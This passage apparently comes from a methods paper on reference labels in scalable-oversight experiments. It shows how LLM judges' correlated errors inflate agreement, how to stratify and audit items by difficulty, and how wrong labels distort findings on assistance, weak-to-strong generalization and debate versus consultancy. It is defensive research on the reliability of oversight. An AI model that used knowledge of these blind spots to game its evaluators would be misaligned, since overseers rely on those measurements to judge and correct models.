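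Judges can also create a lopsided set of verdicts themselves. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six models judged whether AI agents had used software tools correctly. When the judges were given the correct answers, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 79.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.419. Without the correct answers, the information they most needed to judge accurately, agreement rose to 92.6% and kappa to 0.559. The paper attributes the increase to the prompt, which pushed the judges towards a narrower range of verdicts.

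### Agreement between models that make the same mistakes

Researchers without expert labels often compare several models instead, as Zhou, Xi and colleagues did with the graders in their website experiment. The more often the models err on the same items, the weaker the evidence from their agreement.

One way to measure this is to ask how many independent judges would carry the same information as the actual panel. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

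$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models as judges on 1,000 items with known labels. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since the result can't rise above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, they would all have been wrong on less than one item. If all nine also gave the same wrong label on each of those 51, then 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. The answer key may be wrong on some of the 51, since audits have found such mistakes in other benchmarks, but the judges' errors also had a pattern. In 51% of their mistakes on these items, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction", although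 only 16.5% of all items had that label.

Using more varied judges helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Differences in model family or prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev with general language models and found that the two agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when given more computation for reasoning. The results don't show whether the cause is similar training or unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

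*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of comparisons between judges. Its pairs of responses, about 50,000 in total, come from 17 datasets, and 21 models chose the better response in each pair. Each model also separately labelled which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity or factual accuracy. The main analysis leaves out two small models that usually chose the second response.

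When two judges both chose the response that the reference label favoured, they agreed 92.2% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute. When both chose the other response, they still agreed 90.9% of the time. These figures don't measure which response is better or whether either is correct, and they include only the roughly 30% of comparisons on which each judge gave the same answer after the responses swapped places. With a single presentation, the figures fall to 79.3% and 76.2%. On either measure, judges agreed about the attributes almost as often when they went against the label as when they followed it, so a researcher couldn't use that agreement to find the bad verdicts.

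The counts behind these percentages also show how often the judges erred together. Two judges both followed the label in 57% of cases, both went against it in 18.5%, and disagreed in the rest. A single judge went against the label about 31% of the time, so if errors were independent, two judges would both go against it in about 9% of cases, half the actual rate. When two judges agreed, their choice matched the label 76% of the time, compared with 69% for a single judge. If errors were independent, their choice would have matched 84% of the time.

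Disagreeing with the label isn't always a mistake here, because the labels include human preferences, AI preferences and benchmark answers, and many of the pairs have no single right choice. Some of the overlap also comes from items that are hard for every judge, which is the usual reason errors cluster. But in an experiment that uses a model's answers as the reference, the source of the overlap makes no difference to the researcher, who sees two models agree and has no label to check them against.

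Averaging over attributes also hides lower agreement on correctness, the attribute that matters for most reference labels. When judges chose different responses, they agreed on about 84% of attribute comparisons with all 21 models included. They agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66% on which had the more correct final answer and 64% on which was more factually accurate.

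*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a grader shares an error with the model it grades, it marks that error as correct. This can change who scores highest in an experiment.

### Agreement on quality without agreement on difficulty

A good match with human judgments doesn't show that the same cases are hard for a model and for people. The mismatch that Cong and colleagues found in news summaries is even clearer in rank correlations, which compare only the order of the items. The correlation was 0.371 for the quality of the summaries but only 0.089 for the difficulty of the judgments, so how hard a judgment was for people barely predicted how hard it was for the models.

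With only the expert raters and the larger models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.688, but the correlation for difficulty was still only 0.092. The usual validation would have shown a large improvement, even though the match on difficult cases had not improved. A higher overall correlation therefore doesn't mean that a model will do well wherever people find the judgment easy.

### When an overall figure is enough

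An overall figure is often good enough for ranking models. In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, a simple program that checks whether the response contains a reference answer had a Scott's pi of only 0.64, yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (rank correlation 0.99). A grader that is equally strict with every model still ranks them correctly, even though its scores are wrong.

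Averages over many items can also be more reliable than single labels. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people and model judges rate traits such as deference and guardedness in 300 text samples from 25 models. The correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 across traits for single samples, and was substantially higher when the ratings were averaged for each of the 25 models. Averaging cancels random errors but not systematic ones, so it helps least where a reference consistently errs in one direction on hard items.

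If the researcher needs correct labels and not just a ranking, the agreement figure has to come from a task whose difficulty hardly affects the judge. Comparing an answer with a known correct one can be such a task. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers to questions about ordinary texts and company documents, with the correct answers supplied. Half of the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, at a kappa of about 0.80. Han and colleagues also explain that correlation isn't enough for this purpose, because a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low can have a correlation of 0.95 with people and a kappa of only 0.45.

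An overall figure is also enough when it is so high that few of the hard items can be wrong. If a reference is wrong on 0.5% of all items and a tenth of the items are hard, it can be wrong on at most 5% of the hard ones. But a researcher would have to check about 600 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%. Checking all 100 hard items in the set of 1,000 would take a sixth as many checks.

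## Sorting items by difficulty

A researcher who wants to check the hard items separately first has to decide which items are hard. Researchers usually sort all the items by some measure of difficulty and divide the list into groups, or strata. Experts then label items from each stratum, and the researcher reports how often the reference labels match theirs in each one. The researcher has to set the cut points before the experts start, because moving them after seeing the errors can make the reference labels look more or less accurate on the hardest stratum.

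| Measure of difficulty | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question writer's label | The writer's judgment | Models may find other items hard |
| Human success rate or time taken | Many people attempting each item | Expensive, and models may find other items hard |
| Average success rate over a pool of models | Several models' answers and a correct key | Can't rank items that every model or no model solves |
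| Fitted item response difficulty | Many models' answers and a correct key | Holds only for models similar to those in the pool |
| A model's own rating | One prompt per item | Ratings bunch together and rank items poorly |
| Variation among the reference's repeated answers | Several answers per item | Misses errors that the reference makes every time |

### Difficulty for people

Difficulty labels from question writers are the easiest measure to obtain, and many benchmarks include them. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested such labels on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. He had labelled the questions by the number of reasoning steps, with 160 easy ones that needed one step, 182 medium ones, and 64 hard ones that involved several regulations or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only 3 of the 12 models. Llama-3.3-70B's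 accuracy rose from 79% on the easy questions to 91% on the hard ones.

Three of 12 is close to the two expected by chance, since three numbers in random order will be in descending order one time in six. The average accuracy of the 12 models was 80% at all three levels. Pall attributes the steepest of the three declines, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, to his scoring program, which rejected some correct answers because of their format. He suggests that the hard questions state their many steps openly, while a medium question often depends on one subtle clause. A researcher who used these labels to report a reference's accuracy by stratum would probably have found no weak stratum, wherever the errors were.

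Writers' difficulty labels work better in competition mathematics. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared the five human-assigned levels in MATH-500 with difficulties fitted to models' answers. The median fitted difficulty generally rose with the level, but the spread also widened, so the top level contained many problems that were fairly easy for models. On another set of mathematics problems, *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between human ratings and fitted difficulty.

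*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* made a broader comparison, using difficulty scores fitted to thousands of models' answers on six benchmarks. School grade, expert ratings and similar measures mostly had little or no correlation with these scores. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but −0.08 on the harder MATH problems. A measure that works on one benchmark may therefore fail on another in the same subject.

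Success rates among real test-takers are better evidence of human difficulty than a writer's guess. But measuring them requires many people to attempt each item, which is slow and expensive and may leak unreleased questions. Using time taken to measure difficulty has the same problems, and people can also spend a long time on an item and still fail, as the non-experts did on GPQA.

Even a perfect measure of human difficulty might not show where a model errs. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic scoring of short answers, found that agreement among human scorers on an item did not reliably predict how well a model would agree with them. In an oversight experiment, human success rates still help identify items that are hard for the overseer, but evidence from models is needed to find those that are hard for the model producing the reference labels.

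### Difficulty for a pool of models

The simplest way to measure an item's difficulty from models' answers is to take the share of models that answer it correctly. Zhou and colleagues used this share to divide the problems in their study of graders into four equal groups. Fitting an item response model to the same data estimates the items' difficulty and the models' abilities together.

The two measures often give the same order. If every model answers every item, the Rasch model ranks items exactly as the average success rate does, because its difficulty estimate depends only on how many models got the item right. Fitting a statistical model is worthwhile when different AI models have answered different items, or when items differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones.

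Fitted difficulties can be very stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) fitted them to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models on 14,042 MMLU questions. Fitting two random halves of the models separately produced difficulties with a correlation of 0.99. The estimates are therefore precise for this population of models, but the same questions may not be hard for a much stronger model.

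A pool also can't rank items that all its models get right or all get wrong. In Pall's benchmark, all 12 models were right on 143 of the 406 questions, and all were wrong on 5. *MMGist* (2026), which examined 18 benchmarks that combine images and text, found that models averaged more than 90% accuracy on about half of the items. The pool should therefore include models about as capable as the reference, or it will be little help in ranking items in the range where the reference begins to fail.

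### Models as judges of difficulty

Asking a model to rate each item's difficulty is far cheaper and requires neither test-takers nor an answer key. Two studies from October 2026 tested how well this works. Both used questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), for doctors, and the Physician Assistant National Certifying Examination (PANCE). Examinees had already answered these questions, so their difficulty for people was known.

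The first study, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), had 12 models rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, where 80 means harder than 80% of the examination's questions. Ratings from the best judge, Claude Opus 5, had rank correlations with true difficulty of 0.44 on the USMLE and 0.49 on the PANCE. These are higher than the roughly 0.25 that an earlier competition's winning system reached on the USMLE questions, but still low for sorting items. If ratings and true difficulty both follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.44 means that the tenth of items rated hardest contains only about 30% of the truly hardest tenth.

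Most models also rated the questions as too easy. Ratings on this scale should average about 50, but GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 19 on the USMLE and 12 on the PANCE. Its highest ratings were 68 and 58, so a cutoff of 80 would have left the hard stratum empty. Selecting by rank, such as taking the 10% of questions with the highest ratings, avoids an empty stratum, but questions can still tie. Gemma 4 31B used only ten different ratings for 201 USMLE questions.

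Xiong and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 study several hundred questions with their true difficulties and write guides to what distinguished easy questions from hard ones. The guides identified misleading clues and competing plausible answers as sources of difficulty, and gave little weight to question length. One warned judges not to treat a question as easy just because the fact it asks for seems elementary to a language model. That mistake may partly explain the low ratings. With the guides, the models used more of the scale, and agreement on five broad bands of difficulty generally improved. But the rank correlations of all five commercial models fell on both examinations, meaning that they ordered the questions less accurately.

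The second study, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), had six open-weight models choose the harder of two questions. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a statistical model turned the results into one score per question. The best judge's scores had rank correlations with true difficulty of 0.42 on the USMLE and 0.44 on the PANCE, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for the best ratings of single questions. With 10 to 15 comparisons per question, most judges reached about 95% of the accuracy they had with 40. Combining these scores with simple question features and information from models' own attempts to answer the questions gave correlations of 0.45 and 0.48 on new questions, about the same as Claude Opus 5's simple ratings.

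The correlations show how unreliable a rating can be as a substitute for real answers. Both studies measured difficulty for human examinees, though, so the correlations don't show how well a model can predict its own errors or another model's. Other tasks gave similar results. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (Ehara, 2026) had two models assign 10,004 English sentences to six levels of difficulty for language learners. GPT-OSS-120B put 30 sentences in the top two levels, while Qwen3-235B put 436 there. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the difficulty students experienced, so averaging several models' ratings may not help much.

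A researcher can also ask the reference the same question several times and treat varied answers as a sign of difficulty. The second medical study tested a related signal, how evenly a model spread its probability over the answer options. For the best models, this signal had a rank correlation of between 0.29 and 0.39 with difficulty for humans. Variation is easy to measure and comes from the reference itself, but an item will look easy if the reference gives the same wrong answer every time.

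### Leaving the reference out of the pool

If a researcher defines the hard items as those the reference gets wrong, the reference will score zero on them. A milder version of this problem arises whenever the reference is one of the models used to determine difficulty.

Suppose all the items are equally hard, and four models, including the reference, are each right on 80% of them, with independent errors. If the researcher calls an item hard when at most two of the four models get it right, the reference will be right on 46% of the "hard" items and 87.5% of the others. This gap appears because the reference's own mistakes help determine which items count as hard. A larger pool reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. With 15 such models, and "hard" meaning that at most 10 are right, the reference is right on 63% of the hard items and 83% of the others.

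Leaving the reference out and sorting the items by the other models' answers fixes this. In this example, the reference would then score 80% in both strata, as it should. Test designers similarly check whether an item fits the rest of a test by comparing it with the total score on the other items. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) calls this an item–rest statistic.

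The researcher also has to leave out the reference's close relatives, such as other versions of the same model and models trained on its outputs. If a copy that makes the same mistakes replaces the reference in the four-model pool, the reference again scores 46% on the hard items. Public leaderboards contain many such relatives. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, which came from 50 combinations of model family and size.

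*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* provides some evidence that fitted difficulty is not merely circular. It tested Qwen3 models, which were not in its pool, on ten groups of items ordered by difficulty. Their accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. The check is not fully independent, because the leaderboard that supplied the pool also contains earlier Qwen models.

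Zhou and colleagues used the same 15 models to determine difficulty and to grade solutions. This overlap probably matters less in their case, because the study measured how well the models graded solutions rather than how often they solved the problems.

### Mislabelled items in the hard stratum

Average success rates and fitted difficulties both depend on an answer key. If the key is wrong on an easy item, nearly every good model will disagree with it, and the item will look extremely hard. Paquin and Jain cite an estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU's labels are wrong, so such errors are common enough to matter.

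The effect is strongest among items that no model solves. *MMGist* found 695 such items among 23,250, and manual checks showed that 27.8% of those 695 were defective. Some had a wrong answer in the key, some were ambiguous, and others had correct answers that the scoring program could not recognise. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro had carried over into later benchmarks that reused their questions.

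The set of 1,000 items from the previous section has 100 hard items, on which the reference is right 55% of the time. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 easy items that the reference gets right, and all 20 end up in the hard stratum, which now has 120 items. If the researcher scores the reference against the same key, it gets 55 of the 120 right, or 46%, which is below the 55% the researcher wanted to measure. If experts relabel the items, the reference gets 75 right, or 62.5%, which is too high.

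A researcher who needs a model reference often has no answer key. Scoring the pool against the reference's labels would be worse than using a faulty key, because the other models would disagree with the reference wherever it had made an unusual mistake, and those items would be sorted into the hard stratum. A difficulty measure that requires no correct labels avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues repeated their main analyses with such a measure and found the same trends.

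The pattern of the models' answers can help separate mislabelled items from hard ones. On a valid hard item, strong models should succeed more often than weak ones, but on a mislabelled item they often don't. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used correlations between items to flag 50 suspicious questions in each benchmark, and manual checks found flaws in up to 84% of them. Checking flagged items before setting the cut points keeps many mislabelled ones out of the hard stratum.

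### How many hard items to audit

After sorting the items, the researcher has to decide which ones the experts should label. Suppose the experts have time for only 200 of the 1,000 items. A random sample of 200 would contain about 20 of the 100 hard items, though it could easily contain anywhere from 13 to 27. If the reference is right on 11 of 20, its observed accuracy is 55%, but with so few items, its true accuracy could be much higher or lower.

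The Wilson interval, which Pall also uses, gives that range. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ items, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 11 correct out of 20, the interval runs from 34% to 74%. The reference could be wrong on two thirds of the hard items, or it could be right on about three quarters of them.

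The experts could instead label all 100 hard items and a random 100 of the other 900. Suppose the reference is right on 55 of the hard items and 96 of the others. If the experts are right, its accuracy on this experiment's hard items is 55%, with no sampling error. For similar hard items beyond this experiment, the interval is 45% to 64%, about half as wide as before.

This audit deliberately includes too many hard items, so the plain average of 151 correct out of 200, or 75.5%, badly understates the reference's overall accuracy. The researcher has to weight each stratum by its share of the whole set:

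$$\hat p_{\text{overall}} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of items in stratum $h$, $N$ is the total number of items and $\hat p_h$ is the accuracy in that stratum. The result is 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 96%, or 91.9%, close to the true 92.1%. Its margin of error is about 3 points either way, almost the same as for a random audit of 200 items. The researcher gets a much better estimate for the hard items without making the overall estimate noticeably worse.

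Reweighting works even if the measure of difficulty is poor, because the weights depend only on how many items are in each stratum. But the accuracy reported for the hard stratum does depend on the measure. If a hard stratum of 100 items contains only 30 of the 100 truly hard ones, as might happen when a model rates difficulty, the other 70 are easier items on which the reference is right about 96% of the time. The reference would then score about 84% in this stratum, which would hide most of its inaccuracy on the truly hard items.

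### What to report

A report should name the measure of difficulty, list any models in the pool and give the cut points. For each stratum, it should state the number of items, the number audited, the reference's accuracy with an interval, and the share of the experiment's decisive items that fall in that stratum. Decisive items are those that affect the experiment's comparison, such as those on which assisted and unassisted overseers give different answers.

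For the 1,000 items, a report might look like this:

| Stratum | Success rate of unrelated models | Items | Audited | Reference correct | 95% interval | Share of decisive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Above 80% | 700 | 50 | 98% | 90–99.6% | 25% |
| Medium | 40–80% | 200 | 50 | 90% | 79–96% | 35% |
| Hard | Below 40% | 100 | 100 | 55% | 45–64% | 40% |

Here the experts labelled 50 easy and 50 medium items. A random 100 of the 900 would have included only about 22 medium items, too few for a useful estimate. The audit covered all 100 hard items in the set, so the interval for the hard stratum applies to similar items outside the set.

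The decisive items can be a small part of a benchmark. In Pall's data, a third of the questions accounted for 69% of the differences between pairs of models. In the example report, weighting the three strata's accuracies by their shares of the decisive items gives a reference accuracy of 78%, compared with 92% for the whole set. The 78% may still be too high, because it assumes that the reference is as accurate on the decisive items in each stratum as on the others.

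## What wrong reference labels do to an experiment's result

The result of an oversight experiment is usually a difference between two scores, such as the accuracy of overseers with and without assistance. Wrong reference labels distort both scores, so the measured difference can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. The distortion depends on how many labels are wrong and how often the overseer makes the same mistakes as the reference.

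### Independent errors

Suppose there are only two labels, "correct" and "incorrect". An overseer has true accuracy $a$, and the reference is wrong on a share $e$ of the items. The researcher counts the overseer as right whenever the overseer and the reference give the same label, which happens when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on $a(1-e)$ of the items and both are wrong on $(1-a)e$. The overseer's measured accuracy is therefore

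$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

Each point of true accuracy adds only $1-2e$ points to the score, so a true gap between two overseers shrinks by that factor.

| Reference wrong | Overseer with 80% accuracy scores | Overseer with 60% accuracy scores | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 10% | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| 20% | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| 45% | 53% | 51% | 2 points |

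The last row uses the error rate from the hard stratum of the earlier example. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between these two overseers, a researcher would need about 80 items per overseer if the reference labels were perfect, but nearly 10,000 if 45% of them were wrong. A study with a few hundred hard items would usually find no significant difference, even though one overseer makes half as many mistakes as the other.

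Independent errors can't reverse a ranking unless the reference is wrong more than half the time. A researcher who knows $e$ can also correct for the shrinkage, but the correction widens the margin of error.

### Shared errors

Let $c$ be the share of items on which the overseer and the reference are both wrong. The overseer alone is wrong on $(1-a)-c$ of the items, and the reference alone is wrong on $e-c$. With two labels, those are the only items on which they disagree, so the measured accuracy is

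$$1 - [(1-a)-c] - [e-c] = 1-(1-a)-e+2c$$

Here are four overseers scored against a reference that is wrong on 30% of the items:

| Overseer | True accuracy | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 25% | 90% |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Copy of the reference | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Overseer A is 10 points more accurate than B but scores 30 points lower. Even an overseer who is always right would score below B. If errors were independent, A and the reference would both be wrong on 6% of items, close to the 5% in the table. B and the reference would both be wrong on 9%, but they are both wrong on 25%, which could happen only if B tends to make the same mistakes as the reference.

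Two overseers' ranking reverses when the less accurate one shares more errors with the reference and the gap in shared errors is more than half the gap in true accuracy. B ranks higher because it shares 20 points more errors and is only 10 points less accurate. An overseer also scores above its true accuracy whenever it repeats more than half of the reference's errors.

Frontier models share enough errors that using one to make the reference labels can inflate another's measured accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, they were right 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Two judges with that accuracy and correlation would both be wrong on about 21% of the pairs and would agree on about 84%. A researcher who used one judge's choices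 as the reference labels would measure the other's accuracy as about 84% instead of 71%.

On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the three judges were right 92% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The same calculation gives a measured accuracy between 93% and 94%, only slightly too high. Strongly correlated errors have little effect on measured accuracy when the reference is rarely wrong, so a researcher could check for this problem on easy items and find almost no sign of it.

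### More than two answers

When an item has more than two possible answers, the overseer and the reference can both be wrong and still disagree. The overseer therefore gains undeserved credit only when it gives the same wrong answer as the reference, and it loses deserved credit when it is right and the reference is wrong. The total distortion in the overseer's score is the share of items where it gains undeserved credit minus the share where it loses deserved credit.

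If errors are independent and wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, wrong reference labels shrink the measured gap less when questions have more options. With a reference that is wrong on 45% of the items, a true gap of 20 points appears as 2 points with two options, 8 points with four, and 11 points if the questions are so open that two wrong answers never match.

But when models are wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. At that rate, the 8-point gap falls to just under 6 points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. No public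 information links the two models, so choosing a reference model from a different company does not guarantee independent errors.

The paper also used individual models' answers as the key for scoring the other models. Each reference model's key overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. Some of the large overstatements were for models from the reference model's own company. A model stronger than the reference gets no credit for questions that it answers correctly and the reference doesn't. This is a serious problem for research that aims to produce overseers better than any existing judge.

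### Performance gap recovered

Some experiments report a ratio instead of a difference. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how well a strong model performs after training on a weaker model's labels. They trained a small model on correct labels to serve as the weak supervisor, then trained a strong model on the supervisor's labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the strong model covers when it learns from the supervisor:

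$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches its ceiling. With a supervisor at about GPT-2's level, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

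Burns and colleagues used the datasets' own labels as the reference. If a model supplies the labels instead, and its errors are independent and equally common on all items, those errors don't affect PGR, because the top and bottom of the fraction both shrink by $1-2e$. But if the error rate depends on difficulty, each item counts towards the measured gaps with a weight of $1-2e$, using the error rate at its own level of difficulty. Suppose the three models have these true accuracies:

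| Items | Share | Reference wrong | Weight | Weak supervisor | Strong model, weak labels | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 2% | 0.96 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Medium | 20% | 10% | 0.80 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Hard | 10% | 45% | 0.10 | 50% | 54% | 90% |

The true PGR is 8 / 15, or 53%, but the measured PGR is 68%. Hard items make up 27% of the true gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, but only 4% of the measured gap. The strong model's poor recovery on those items (4 points out of 40) therefore barely lowers the measured PGR. If it had recovered most on the hard items, the measured PGR would have been too low.

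The distortion can be larger if the ceiling model also wrote the reference labels, because it then scores 100% against its own labels. Suppose the true accuracies are 60% for the supervisor, 70% for the strong model trained on its labels and 80% for the ceiling model, so the true PGR is 50%. If the supervisor's and the trained model's errors are independent of the ceiling model's, they score 56% and 62%, and the measured PGR is 6 / 44, or 14%. If the trained model repeats all of the ceiling model's errors while the supervisor's remain independent, the trained model scores 90% and the measured PGR is 77%. Some repetition is likely, because the trained model and the ceiling model start as the same pretrained model in this design.

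### A finding that assistance helps

If errors in the reference labels are independent of the assistant's errors, assistance helps more than the study reports. But the assistant is usually a model, which may make the same mistakes as the reference.

Suppose the reference is wrong on 20% of the items and an unassisted overseer is right on 70%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6% of the items, and the overseer scores 62% against the reference. With assistance, the overseer is still right on 70%, but both are wrong on 16% because the assistant tends to make the same mistakes as the reference. The overseer's score rises to 82%. The study would report a 20-point benefit from assistance that did not improve accuracy.

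Overseers seem to adopt their assistants' mistakes. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave weak judges a stronger critic's opinion of a solution. For a judge from the Qwen3.5 family, recall (roughly, how often it recognised the right verdict) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is probably due to harder questions, since the critic is more likely to err on those. Still, Elasky and colleagues think the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic, although they were prompted to check the solution themselves. Reference labels made by a model from the critic's family would have marked some of this rubber-stamping as correct.

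The RewardBench results give a rough estimate of the effect on items where the reference is usually right. Suppose an unassisted overseer performs like one of the small open-weight judges, which averaged 66%. With assistance, it adopts the verdicts of a frontier model that is right 92% of the time, and the reference is another frontier model with the same accuracy. The true benefit is 26 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the study would measure a benefit of about 22 points. With the error correlations in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (0.07 between frontier and small judges, 0.56 among the three frontier judges), it would measure about 28. The two distortions roughly cancel here, but a researcher can't count on that for hard items, where the reference is wrong much more often.

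Good assistance can also lower the measured score. If the overseer and the reference share the same wrong answer on five of every hundred items, and assistance leads the overseer to correct all five, true accuracy rises by 5 points. Measured accuracy falls by 5 because the corrected answers no longer match the reference. Researchers would then conclude that the assistance was harmful.

### A finding that one protocol beats another

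Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared two of the best-known protocols, or set procedures for overseeing a model, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. In consultancy, one model argues for a single answer and takes questions from the judge. With the datasets' labels as the reference, judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random.

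In another version, the consultant or one of the debaters argued for the answer it preferred. Judges were much more likely to notice a wrong answer in debate than in consultancy, but they did slightly worse in debate when the answer was right.

Suppose a researcher repeats this version on new questions, with reference labels from a model in the same family as the debaters. When a debater prefers a wrong answer, the label will often be that same answer. Scoring against these labels then credits a consultancy judge who accepts the wrong answer and marks down a debate judge who rejects it. If Overseer A were the debate judge and Overseer B the consultancy judge, debate would be 10 points better than consultancy but appear 30 points worse.

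Wrong reference labels can make debate look more accurate than it is if debate makes the judge more likely to give the same wrong answers. A researcher therefore has to consider whether each protocol changes which errors the judge makes, as well as how many. Using reference labels from another company's model should reduce the problem but may not remove it, since models from different companies also share errors.

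### A finding that the overseer fails on hard items

An overseer can seem to fail on hard items even if its accuracy doesn't change with difficulty. Suppose an overseer is right on 90% of easy, medium and hard items alike, and the reference has the error rates from the PGR example. If the overseer's errors are independent of the reference's, the overseer scores 88% on the easy items, 82% on the medium ones and 54% on the hard ones. The study would report that oversight breaks down as tasks get harder.

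On these hard items, any overseer whose errors are independent of errors in the reference labels scores between 45%, if it is always wrong, and 55%, if it is always right. An overseer that is 90% accurate disagrees with the reference on 46% of the items and is right in 88% of those disagreements. A researcher who read through its apparent failures would mostly be reading correct judgments.

Wrong reference labels can also hide a real failure. An overseer that is right on only 55% of the hard items scores 100% on them if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the reference. This is most likely when the overseer is, or relies on, a model from the same family as the one that produced the labels.

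### One set of predictions, two references

The most direct measurement of these effects comes from *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026), a study of models that outline the bones and discs of the neck on MRI scans. A radiologist had reviewed and revised the outlines for about 40% of the scans in the dataset. A model trained on those revised outlines had produced the rest.

Juni and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of expert and machine-made outlines and another on expert outlines only. They then scored the first model's predictions for 76 new scans using the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap from 0 to 1. The predictions scored 0.897 against expert outlines and 0.973 against the second model's predictions. Both models had learned from some of the same expert outlines, and Juni and colleagues conclude that the models had come to share systematic errors.

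The choice of reference also changed the answer to the study's main question, whether the model works equally well for patients of different sex, race and age. None of 63 statistical tests showed a significant difference when the model was scored against expert outlines, but 11, all for age, did when it was scored against the machine-made outlines.

This happened even though the measured gap between the best and worst age groups' median scores shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6. Juni and colleagues attribute the result to a smaller spread of scores within each group, with the standard deviation falling from 0.058 to 0.014, which made a tiny gap easier to detect. That may not be the whole explanation, because the gap and the spread shrank by similar factors and the test compares only the ranks of the scores.

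The counts also make the reversal look larger than it is. Patients aged 60 and over had the lowest scores with either reference. For the main age comparison, the test statistic with expert outlines corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03 before correction for multiple tests, so the machine-made outlines turned a borderline result into a significant one. The inflated score is stronger evidence than the reversal because the predictions were identical with both references. But the study covers one hospital's scans and one model design, and the machine-made reference was nearly a copy of the model under test.

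Machine-made labels can also exaggerate a difference. Juni and colleagues cite earlier work by Parikh and colleagues on breast MRI, in which the labels were biased against one group of patients. The ratio of the groups' success rates was 0.871 with expert labels and 0.815 with machine-made ones, so the model looked less fair than it was.

### Evidence from oversight research

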